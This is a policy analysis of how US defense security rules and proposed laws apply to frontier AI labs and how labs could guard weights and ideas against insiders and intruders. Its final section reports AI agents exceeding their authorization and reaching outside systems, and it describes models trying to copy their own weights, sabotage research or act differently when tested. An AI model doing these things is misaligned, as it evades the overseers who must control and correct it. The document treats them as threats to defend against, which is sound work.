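ISOO could not tell whether agencies had really cut their spending by four-fifths in two years and then tripled it, or had changed how they counted it. Older figures have the same problem. In fiscal 2016 the cost of security management rose by 73 percent, partly because one agency better understood what belonged in the category. ISOO warned in its next report that nobody could audit or reconstruct the numbers agencies sent in.

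An official comparison of insider and intrusion risks would help even without good accounts. The main published documents each cover only one side or address a different question. ISOO's cost reports cover classified information, the 2020 rule estimates the cost of changes to the NISPOM, and DoD's program rule estimates the cost of CMMC. GAO (2026) lists cyberattacks and insider threats together among the dangers to industry, but does not rank them for funding. It also reports that DCSA identified thousands of likely foreign attempts in 2023 to get classified information and technology from companies. MITRE looked at clearances, CUI and cybersecurity together, but set out to measure the burden on companies in time, cost and working hours, not the number of thefts prevented.

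DoD may have compared the two internally when it set its budgets, but it would have had to guess at the cost of contractors' insider threat programs because its own survey did not list that cost separately.

The timing and structure of the rules therefore suggest that scandals and separate offices explain what DoD did. They don't show that the result was wasteful, because an agency that responds to a newspaper story can still, partly by luck, fund something that works.

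ISOO recommended in 2018 that agencies' budgets include a separate line for the cost of protecting classified information. A similar line for insider threat programs would be easy to add and would finally show what they cost. To learn what the money prevents, DoD would have to vary the effort and measure the results. For example, it could give some contractors extra help with monitoring a year before others and compare what each group catches.

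## How far do these rules already reach frontier AI labs?

A frontier lab that sells to DoD must protect the government information it receives, but the defense rules in force do not require it to protect model weights it trained for commercial customers. If the lab handles CUI, the cyber clauses apply to the computers that hold it. If it needs classified information, it must get a facility clearance and run an insider threat program. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires DoD to set security requirements for the AI systems it buys, including their weights. That section binds DoD, so labs have no obligations under it until DoD puts the requirements into contracts.

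### What a lab takes on when it sells to DoD

In 2025, DoD awarded four AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Mondaq's *AI implications in Senate and House committees versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. A lab's obligations under the existing rules depend on the information it handles, not on how capable its model is.

| What the lab does | Main duties | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
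| Sells DoD an off-the-shelf product and receives no CUI | Ordinary contract terms | Weights, training computers and staff |
| Handles CUI under a DoD contract | The 7012 clause, the 110 NIST requirements and a self-assessment | Separate systems that hold no CUI |
| Stores a defense contractor's CUI as a cloud provider | FedRAMP Moderate security or its equivalent, and help with incidents | Separate research systems |
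| Works with classified information | A facility clearance, the NISPOM and an insider threat program | Most unclassified research and the uncleared staff who do it |

A lab can end up with CUI by accident. Suppose an engineer at Calder Forge pastes part of the blade drawing into the lab's chatbot to ask about tolerances. The lab now holds CUI for a defense contractor, and Calder Forge has broken its contract unless the service meets the FedRAMP standard. Calder Forge was responsible for checking that, and the lab may never find out that it holds CUI.

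A facility clearance reaches further into a lab than the cyber clauses do. A cleared lab that caught a foreign agent copying its commercial weights would have to report the incident to the FBI. But the NISPOM does not require the lab to secure those weights or look for the agent, because the lab's insider threat program covers cleared employees and classified information. A lab with 3,000 employees could clear 60 of them for government work and leave most of the people who train its models out of the program.

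### Why commercial weights may be neither classified nor CUI

Larkfield is a hypothetical lab that uses investors' money to train a general-purpose model on public web pages and licensed books. It sells the model to businesses that want help writing software. The government has not supplied Larkfield with anything or ordered anything from it.

Larkfield's weights are therefore not CUI, just as a blade design that a firm develops for airline customers is not. Officials also can't classify the weights just because they find that the model would be dangerous in foreign hands. Under Executive Order 13526, they can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it.

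Now suppose DoD buys the model and Larkfield installs a copy on a classified network. DoD will protect that copy like everything else on the network. Larkfield then trains another copy on Air Force maintenance records marked as CUI. The retrained weights are arguably CUI too, since Larkfield made them for DoD and a user might get the model to repeat the records.

Neither change affects the original weights in Larkfield's data center. A thief who copies them gets the same weights as one who breaks into the classified network, but the defense rules let Larkfield decide how well to protect the originals. Prosecutors could charge the thief with stealing trade secrets, as they did Chenguang Gong, but only after someone discovered the theft.

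### What Section 1513 covers

Section 1513 became law in December 2025. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, the section covers any AI system that DoD acquires and the components involved in developing and deploying it. The components include source code, model weights, details of methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and software for testing whether the system can be trusted.

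This definition could fill much of the gap at Larkfield. The original weights are a component of a system DoD bought, so DoD could require Larkfield to secure them even though they are neither classified nor CUI. The requirements would also apply to companies that store or host such systems for DoD, which could include Larkfield's cloud provider.

The word "acquired" leaves some doubt. If DoD pays for access over the internet and never holds a copy, Larkfield could argue that DoD acquired a service. I think the broader reading is better, because the definition includes components that customers rarely receive, such as training data.

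On either reading, the definition covers only systems DoD has bought. Larkfield's next model would be outside it while in training, though a foreign rival would probably want it more than the model DoD bought. If the two models share training methods, Larkfield would have to protect the methods but not the new weights. A lab that doesn't work on any system for DoD would not have to protect anything.

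The framework must cover insider risk, theft, tampering, poisoned training data, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Congress has therefore combined risks that DoD's older rules divide between clearances and contracts. DoD must also match the level of security to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. This is a better test for model weights than the CUI test, which depends on where the information came from.

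The strictest requirements apply to highly capable AI systems that would most interest skilled attackers. The requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks and the systems that run its weapons and intelligence work. DoD has to decide what "similar" means. It could require isolated networks, close monitoring of users, government-approved equipment or all of these, and the cost to a lab would vary enormously depending on the choice.

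### What about the lab's own staff?

The insider provision covers risk "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense". Read literally, it applies to an Air Force officer who copies Larkfield's model but not to a Larkfield researcher who does the same. The researcher is more worrying because she may have access to the original weights, the training code and the plans for the next model.

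DoD could still cover insiders at AI labs. The framework has to address all relevant aspects of security, and its provision on theft applies regardless of who the thief is. The strictest requirements could also cover insiders, because the government monitors what its own users do on classified systems and could ask for similar monitoring wherever a lab keeps its weights.

But Section 1513 does not clearly require DoD to do this, and the history of the older rules suggests it might not. If the officials who run CMMC also write the AI requirements, they will start from a standard that requires very little monitoring of employees, and labs could end up with the same gap in monitoring as machine shops.

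### Extending a suspended program

Section 1513 requires DoD to build on existing standards as far as it can, including NIST's 800-series publications and CMMC. When Congress passed the section, the first phase of CMMC had just begun. Seven months later, DoD suspended the third-party stage.

The suspension doesn't prevent DoD from carrying out Section 1513, because the CMMC rules still exist and DoD could add AI requirements to the self-assessments. But a lab would then grade how well it protects its own weights, and it could be as wrong as MORSECORP was. DoD also suspended Level 3, the part of CMMC meant to stop advanced attackers and the natural starting point for the strictest AI requirements.

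DoD suspended certification because of the cost to small companies and the shortage of assessors. Those reasons apply much less to frontier labs, which are few and can afford an assessment. DoD could send its own assessors to the labs and leave certification suspended for everyone else, although it might have trouble finding people who understand how a lab stores and uses model weights.

### The cost of slowing down

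Before imposing requirements, DoD must weigh their security benefits against how much they would slow AI development and deployment. It must also consider the effect on US technological leadership and design the requirements so officials can compare the tradeoffs openly.

This is a sensible instruction, because security measures differ greatly in how much they delay work. Requiring a second employee's approval before anyone copied a full set of weights might take Larkfield a few minutes each time, while requiring every researcher to pass a government background investigation first could delay projects for months.

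The delays a security rule causes are easier to measure than the thefts it prevents. A lab can tell DoD that a rule would delay its next model by six weeks, but nobody can say with similar confidence how many thefts the rule would prevent. If officials count only what they can measure, they will tend to reject useful rules. They should also consider that the country can lose its technological lead through theft, since a rival that copies the weights avoids the expense of training them.

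### The June report and the missing rule

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. It does require DoD to update the congressional defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, a commentary published after that date, treats the framework's content as the open question. Section 1513 does not require DoD to publish the update, and neither the update nor a draft contract rule appears to be public.

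CMMC took almost six years to get from an act of Congress into contracts, and at that pace AI requirements would arrive in late 2031. DoD could move faster, because Section 1513 allows it to amend the DFARS or "take other similar action", and DoD has already used class deviations to change the cyber clauses without waiting for a full rulemaking.

Section 1512, a companion provision, covers the AI systems DoD itself uses. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives deadlines of 180 days for a security policy and August 31, 2026, for a report on threats and defenses. The provision may improve security for the copy on the classified network, but it doesn't directly protect the one in Larkfield's data center.

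### Advice from the NSA

Section 6601 of the same act orders the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says the agency must identify weaknesses in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain. Lawfare reports that the agency's AI Security Center is responsible for the work.

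Neither description limits the guidance to models that DoD buys, so it could help protect Larkfield's unreleased model, or a lab with no government contracts. The NSA also knows more than any company about how foreign intelligence services break into networks. But labs don't have to follow the guidance, and a lab racing competitors may put off the expensive parts. DoD could make the guidance compulsory for its suppliers by including it in the Section 1513 requirements.

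The government has no general licensing system for AI that could impose the same security on every lab. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump rejected the idea that security requires one, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. For now, contracts are therefore DoD's main way to make labs protect their weights.

### What S. 4656 would add

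On the same day, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, a senator would have to introduce it again.

The bill would require reports from any company that develops or provides a frontier model to DoD under contract. The Secretary of Defense would decide which models count as frontier models, based on their importance to national security. The table compares the proposed duty with the existing one.

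| | The 7012 clause | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force | Proposed |
| What a company must report | Cyber incidents affecting covered defense information or the systems that hold it | Seven kinds of incident, including theft of weights |
| Theft of commercial weights | Not by itself | Yes |
| Deadline after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours for theft, foreign attempts to get in, supply chain compromises and tampering; 7 days for vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior |
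| First recipient | DC3, through DoD's website | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Evidence | Keep system images for 90 days and submit malware | No specific duty |
| Notice to Congress | None in the clause | Within 7 days of the report |

The most important difference is that once a lab supplies a frontier model to DoD, it would have to report incidents affecting any model it develops, trains or hosts. Larkfield would have to report the theft of its unreleased weights, which Section 1513 probably doesn't cover.

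The bill also covers foreign adversaries' attempts to get sensitive AI information through insider threats, compromised personnel and hidden affiliations. A researcher who sold training methods to a foreign government would fall under this provision even if she never touched the weights. If she took the methods to an American competitor, the lab might not have to report it, but it would have to report theft of the weights whoever the buyer was.

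Another provision would require a lab to report an attempt by a model, acting on its own, to copy its weights out of the lab's systems or to break into the systems that store them. The older rules were written with human thieves in mind and have no such requirement.

Two of the bill's reporting provisions need clearer drafting. A serious weakness that could allow theft of weights seems to fit both the 72-hour and 7-day reporting categories. The bill also lets the Secretary add incidents that need "timely notice" but sets no deadline for reporting them. DoD guidance could settle both points, but DoD would have 90 days to issue it, and new contracts would need the reporting clause after only 30 days.

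S. 4656 would also add a reporting channel. If a spy stole both weights and CUI from a cleared lab's network, the lab could have to report to the under secretary, DC3, the FBI and DCSA. More fundamentally, the bill is about learning of incidents, and its reporting section sets no standard for preventing them, so the bill would work best alongside the Section 1513 requirements.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

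Congress could also change this through the next defense authorization act. The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, by 219 to 206, but a Senate attempt to begin debate had failed eight days earlier (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). As of mid-November, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

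The House bill would create a DoD program for reporting AI incidents. The subcommittee's May draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, defines an incident as something an AI system does, such as causing harm or operating outside its approved limits. The theft of a model's weights doesn't fit that definition if the model itself has caused no such problem. A security flaw in the model could qualify as a vulnerability, but the draft doesn't specifically require anyone to report a theft.

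The same draft set a goal of deploying new AI systems on DoD's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, while still following the Section 1513 framework. Thirty days is very little time to inspect a lab's security, so DoD would have to check the lab before the model's release. Checking earlier would also be better because a foreign intelligence service can steal the weights as soon as the lab has trained them.

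Another House provision could make it harder for DoD to apply a new AI security clause to labs. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a section that would limit the use of certain contract clauses for commercial products. Because labs sell commercial products, DoD might need an exception to apply the new clause to them. The effect depends on the final wording.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill lists security standards for AI agents within DoD and grants to help small businesses pay for CMMC Level 2 certificates. Neither would do much to secure a frontier lab's weights, though the grants suggest that the committee expects certification to continue.

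The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan offered in June, is the proposal that deals most directly with the weights. It would have DoD prepare strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems, and the key insights behind them, from foreign governments. DoD would also define which systems would pose a grave threat if stolen and consider borrowing from the Department of Energy's handling of Restricted Data.

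Restricted Data is a category of nuclear information that the law protects whether or not the government produced it. A similar category for AI could cover Larkfield's weights from the moment it trained them, even if DoD never bought the model. It could also bar Larkfield's uncleared researchers from working on their own model. The amendment would only have DoD study such an approach, and Congress would probably have to pass another law to impose it on private labs.

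## What could a frontier AI lab borrow, and what should it change?

A frontier lab has one big advantage over the defense supply base because it can keep its most valuable files, such as model weights, in a few places and watch them closely. Its research ideas are much harder to protect because they spread through ordinary conversation, and most of its staff have never been through government vetting. The defense practices most worth copying are close monitoring of the weights, a single official who can see both personnel and computer records, and assessment by outsiders. A lab would have to change self-scoring and long chains of supplier duties the most, because they worked badly in defense.

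### Weights, ideas and people

DoD's drawings pass through thousands of suppliers and every copy needs protection, while a lab can keep its weights in a handful of data centers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives two reasons why weights are easier to guard than a model's design. Weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorized copy is easier to notice or block. Most employees who use the weights don't need to read the file, so the lab can let them query the model without letting them copy the weights.

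Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. They acknowledge that it might prevent a lab from training one model across several distant data centers. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical lab, has 2 terabytes of weights and sets the limit at 1 megabyte per second. That is enough for more than 100,000 words of text a second, but a thief who used the whole connection would need 23 days to copy the weights.

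The limit doesn't protect ideas. In a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that some of the most important techniques in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method takes computers and skilled engineers to use but can be applied to every later model.

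Labs have not always used their advantage. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep model weights on their laptops.

### Thefts from AI companies

The best-documented theft from a frontier lab was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. In 2024, the US Department of Justice alleged that he had taken more than 500 files. A 2025 indictment raised the number to more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. They would have helped a rival train models, but they were not model weights.

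Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. The Justice Department said this set off no alarms, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*.

Meanwhile a Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. They also said that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google in late 2023 or early 2024. A check on departing employees would have come more than seven months after the last upload, even later than in Gong's case at HRL.

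A lab should not count on the fear of prison to stop a thief who expects to become rich. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026, but in August the judge threw out the espionage counts (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Gong received 46 months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

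Labs also accuse each other. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential material about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. xAI sued OpenAI the next month, and OpenAI denied wrongdoing. These complaints give only one side's account, but they are a reminder that someone who steals from a lab may take the material to a nearby competitor.

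There is less public evidence of network theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one and arguably two cases, at Meta and the French company Mistral, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both companies had given the models to selected outsiders before the leaks. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, mentions reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. It also describes a more recent cluster of reported security lapses at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

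Like the record for defense contractors, this one overrepresents cases that prosecutors can bring to court. It shows that both kinds of theft happen at AI companies, but it has far too few cases to rank them.

### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND report introduced the five security levels that labs and their critics now use. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and staff at frontier labs, and defines each level by the attacker it should stop.

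| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but much more access |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
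| 5 | The same services' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND put insiders and criminal groups together at level 3 because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. But the measures overlap only partly, so a lab could stop criminal hackers and still be very vulnerable to a dishonest researcher. RAND also assumed an insider with modest resources. A researcher working for a foreign intelligence service would have an insider's access along with a state's money and training.

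Two longer documents have built on the levels. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard adapts the NIST catalogue from which DoD's cyber rules also derive, and would put model weights in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections. It comes from a task force that wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to cover research ideas after consulting 20 experts, who were most worried about human spying. Sella Nevo, who led the first RAND report, has since called for a national effort to reach level 5 (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

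### What labs say they defend against

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard shows how a lab can leave out the hardest cases. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insiders compromised by a state, from its scope (Anthropic (2026)). Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The standard required the company to be highly protected against *non-state* attackers trying to steal model weights.

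Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps those protections as a minimum. It says security roughly at RAND's level 4 would probably be necessary once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic reasons that it might fall behind if it slowed down to meet a standard its rivals ignored, and that this would make the world less safe.

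This makes some sense when several labs have equally good models, because a foreign government would steal from the lab with the weakest security. It makes much less sense for the lab with the best model, since its weights are the ones most worth taking. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. The company promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risks are contained.

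Other developers' security commitments also vary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The promise applies only once its models prove dangerous enough, and it sets no date for protection against state-level actors. The International AI Safety Report says some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The newsletter essay puts frontier labs at about level 3, but that is one outside estimate.

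DoD's insider rules were meant to catch thieves such as a trusted employee working for a foreign government. Anthropic left that kind of thief out of its main security standard, though a lab may do more than it promises.

### A single accountable official

Larkfield should have someone like Ruth at Calder Forge, whose job is to connect warning signs that other departments see separately. The role would mainly hinder insider theft. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer who answers for its safety policy, but the officer's listed duties do not include running an insider threat program.

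If managers at Calder Forge ignore Ruth, DCSA can suspend the company's clearance. An insider threat official at an AI lab has no such regulator to rely on, only the support of executives who want to release the next model. The lab's official therefore needs the power to cut off anyone's access to the weights immediately and the right to go directly to the board.

The insider threat official's authority has to extend to executives. Peter Williams stole from the business he ran at a cleared contractor, which was required to have such an official. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry similarly call for controls against model misuse that bind everyone up to the chief executive.

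### Combining personnel and computer records

Ding's badge trick might have failed if anyone had compared his badge records with his laptop's connection records. If his laptop connected from China on a day when his badge opened a door in California, one of the records had to be misleading. Combining records can catch insiders like him and impostors hired under false identities.

A private company can't see most of what the government checks, such as changes to criminal records or secret contacts with foreign officials. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that most technology companies' background checks are not good enough for staff with access to sensitive AI systems, and proposes clearances or something like them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest five tiers of vetting, with the highest including interviews with employees and their references. They call this the strongest feasible private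 substitute for government clearances, but leave open whether it would be enough.

In defense, efforts to combine records often failed because people and offices did not share information. Members of Jack Teixeira's unit withheld what they knew, and DoD offices did not always send serious cases to the central analysis center. Larkfield should start with facts it already holds, such as resignations, leave, badge use and declared outside jobs. Checking these is less intrusive than checking debts, and they are more closely connected to the thefts by Ding and Gong.

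### Monitoring where weights are held

Close monitoring of the weights is the best of the seven practices for a lab, because it works against both dishonest employees and intruders using an employee's password. In 2024 Anthropic listed several planned controls of this kind. Employees would need a reason and a colleague's approval to get temporary access, and fake weights would serve as bait for anyone looking where they shouldn't.

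The lab lacks full control of its hardware. Thiergart and colleagues report that current AI chips don't yet meet the requirements of level 5. For example, the AI chip in one leading Nvidia design can't enforce memory protection without relying on the computer's main processor. Chip makers need years to make such changes, so a lab has to request them early.

DoD had strong monitoring on classified networks but left it optional on many others. In 2015, GAO found that only three of six DoD components knew what normal computer activity looked like. Larkfield could leave a similar gap in coverage by watching its weights and neglecting its research code, which a thief would take if he wanted to build the next model himself.

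### Fast reports and preserved evidence

Reporting a theft quickly can stop the intruder from using the same method at another lab, although it does not bring back the files. In an insider case, quick reporting gives the FBI a chance to find the stolen copy before the thief passes it on.

Defense contractors have a legal duty to report to DC3. A lab has no equivalent duty to report the theft of its commercial weights, though S. 4656 would create one for DoD's suppliers. A lab that reports voluntarily risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while its competitors get most of the benefit. The labs could agree now to report thefts to one government office, which would warn the other labs without naming the victim.

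DoD's 72-hour rule favors companies with poor logs, because the 72 hours start only when the company discovers an incident. Larkfield should treat an unexplained large transfer out of its weight storage as an incident, even before anyone proves theft. It should also keep access logs for years. Ding's first upload came about 19 months before he left Google, and an investigator with only 90 days of logs would have missed all his uploads.

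### A scored baseline

A security baseline mostly hinders thefts that depend on a basic lapse, such as a missing second login step or an old account that nobody closed. DoD's version failed in two ways. Companies such as MORSECORP graded themselves wrongly, and a company could score high despite one serious weakness, as Calder Forge did.

RAND's levels avoid the second problem in principle, because a lab must withstand a whole class of attackers to reach a level. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that their benchmarks are not a complete standard, and the benchmarks don't rank the measures within each level. The level 5 draft is version 0.1 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. So labs' greatest need here is an agreed public standard detailed enough to score against.

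A frontier AI lab could begin by reporting four security levels instead of one. Suppose Larkfield rates itself 4 for protecting weights from intruders, 3 for protecting weights from employees, 2 for protecting ideas from intruders and 1 for protecting ideas from employees. Reporting only the average, 2.5, would hide how poorly it protects ideas from employees, which is the weakness a thief will exploit.

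### Outside assessment

Outside assessors can find weaknesses that insiders or outside hackers could use, and they are the obvious remedy for inflated self-scores. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but the review checks only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether those procedures worked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is public only in redacted form, partly to reveal less to attackers about its current protections. That is a fair reason, but only someone with inside access can then judge whether the protections work well.

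Assessors should test a lab's defenses against states by trying to steal something from it. The people best qualified to imitate a foreign intelligence service mostly work for governments, so a private lab would need government help.

Because there are so few frontier labs, the shortage of assessors that contributed to the failure of CMMC certification is less of a concern here, but the conflict of interest is a greater one. A firm with only a handful of possible clients has a strong financial reason not to fail any of them. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports address this by excluding organizations that have a financial interest in the company and avoiding those whose success depends entirely on it and similar companies. Labs could adopt the same rules for security assessors and pay the assessors from a common fund. They would also have to protect the assessors'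 findings, which would show a thief where a lab's security is weak.

### Duties for cloud providers and suppliers

A lab that rents its computers has to trust the company that owns the data center. Requiring suppliers to meet security rules too would make it harder for thieves to get in through a cloud provider, a contractor or an early customer, as in the leaks at Meta and Mistral. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to check important suppliers continuously and extend the requirements to those suppliers' subcontractors.

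DoD can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms, but if a chip supplier rejects a lab's terms, the lab may have no one else to buy from. The lab also uses free software whose developers never signed a contract with anyone. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even weak attackers could exploit this kind of software.

In defense, suppliers that received drawings also took on the duty to protect them, but the drawings were shared too widely. Heat-treating companies received whole designs, and contracting offices did not always know who held controlled unclassified information (CUI). A lab should concentrate on giving its suppliers less information and access. It can encrypt the weights so that the cloud provider's staff can't read them, and it can test outside software on separate computers before giving it access to anything valuable.

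### Four thefts at a lab

The four-case table for defense contractors divided material into classified information and CUI. A lab needs to divide its own into weights and ideas.

| Theft | Likely method | Best defense | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee takes weights | Copying from a system she is allowed to use | A second person's approval and a limit on outgoing data | Two employees working together |
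| Intruder takes weights | A stolen login or tampered software | Isolated computers and encrypted weights | Tampered hardware |
| Employee takes ideas | Notes, memory or a new job | Limiting how many people know the whole method | Whatever she remembers |
| Intruder takes ideas | Reading messages, documents and code | Separating projects and securing laptops | One short document |

The weakest row covers the employee who takes ideas. Like the uncleared engineer who sells CUI, she needs the material for her job. But she may not have to copy anything, so better logs would help less in her case.

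Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalization, which means splitting research so that no single person knows everything. This hinders AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas across projects. Larkfield could reduce this problem by restricting access to an idea only while it is valuable. Some techniques give a lab an advantage of a few weeks before others discover them, so protecting those for years would be wasteful.

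### One team or two?

The main argument for having one team handle both insider threats and outside hacking is that the same attacker can use both routes. An intelligence service might recruit an engineer to learn how the network works and then send its hackers in. Separate teams would each see half of that operation. Both kinds of investigation also use the same logs, and in the first hours nobody may know whether the person using an account is its owner.

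A single budget also lets a lab apply the marginal-benefit test. DoD's separate offices had little reason to ask whether the next dollar would do more good in the other's program, but a lab can have one person answer that question.

There are good arguments against a complete merger. A joint team could spend all its time on intrusions, because they are urgent and an employee's gradual change of loyalty is not. The two kinds of work also require different skills. Among the experts in the second RAND study, some with traditional cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that advanced physical security was worth the money, while most of those from intelligence backgrounds thought it essential for defending against states. And a team that reads everyone's messages and personnel files has a great deal of power, including the power to hide thefts by its own members.

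The best arrangement is two specialist groups under one accountable official, with one budget. Both groups should see the access logs, but only the insider group should see personnel records, and only for cases it has opened. Someone outside the insider group should review its searches.

### Researchers, whistleblowers and foreign nationals

Strict security could drive researchers away, and a lab that loses its best people to a less strict rival also loses their ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found this to be among the most disputed subjects in their study. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were costly and necessary to stop skilled attackers, but they disagreed about whether the benefits were worth it.

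At level 3 for research ideas, staff could not use personal devices for research and the lab would analyze their computer activity, conditions that employees of many banks would find familiar. Level 4 adds travel rules, reports on personal relationships and reviews of social media. Level 5 could include living on site. Larkfield should start by strictly protecting its weights, because few people need direct access to them, and reserve the harsher personal rules for a small number of volunteers who know the most sensitive methods.

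The second worry is that a system built to catch thieves will also catch employees who report danger to the public. Anthropic says it wants to log all critical AI development work and use AI to look for worrying behavior by insiders. The same policy promises anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contract terms that stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. The monitoring can conflict with the promise of anonymity, since a complaint written on a company laptop may be traced to its author.

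A lab should protect whistleblowers better than Executive Order 13587 does, because they can't go to court to enforce the order's protection. It should run its reporting channel outside its monitored systems and write a ban on trying to find out who uses the channel into employment contracts. These measures would also help security, because an employee who trusts the official channel has less reason to take documents home. The second RAND report puts whistleblower protection at level 2, one level below formal insider threat programs.

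Foreign nationals have the most to fear from a badly designed program. Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and the Ding case will tempt managers to watch Chinese colleagues more closely. But nationality is a poor way to find thieves. Ding was a lawful permanent resident, Williams was Australian, and all 209 spies in Herbig's study were Americans. If Larkfield watched 500 foreign employees to find one thief, it would insult 499 honest people and leave its other employees unwatched. US law also restricts discrimination by national origin.

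Foreign governments sometimes threaten the relatives of people who work abroad, so the risk is real. Larkfield should apply the same monitoring to everyone with the same access, and offer confidential help to anyone who comes under pressure. Engineers are more likely to report a threat if they expect help than if they expect to lose their jobs.

### Do AI agents belong in the program?

In 2026, labs disclosed incidents in which their own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) exceeded their authorization. Some of the agents got into systems outside the lab. An agent that can read a lab's code and run commands has much the same access as an employee, so the lab's insider threat program should cover that access too.

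Thiergart and colleagues describe a distinct form of insider threat in which a model tries to copy itself out or sabotage research. They think most defenses against it are the same as those against states, though their draft does not yet include any AI-specific defenses. Agents can also make human insiders more dangerous. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that internal models give a malicious employee powerful tools as well as something valuable to steal. Even a harmless coding assistant might show a researcher material from a project she isn't allowed to see.

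The monitoring half of an insider program suits AI agents well. Larkfield can record every command an agent gives without concern for its privacy, limit its access to one task, and shut it down without a hearing. The personnel half doesn't fit, because an agent has no debts or travel records to check. Testing has to replace vetting, but it is imperfect because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

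Unlike employees, a thousand agents can also be copies of one model and share the same fault. A rule that two approvers must agree to a transfer of weights gives little protection if both are copies, so at least one should be a person. Each agent should also have a named employee responsible for its access, and the accountable official should be able to suspend every copy at once.
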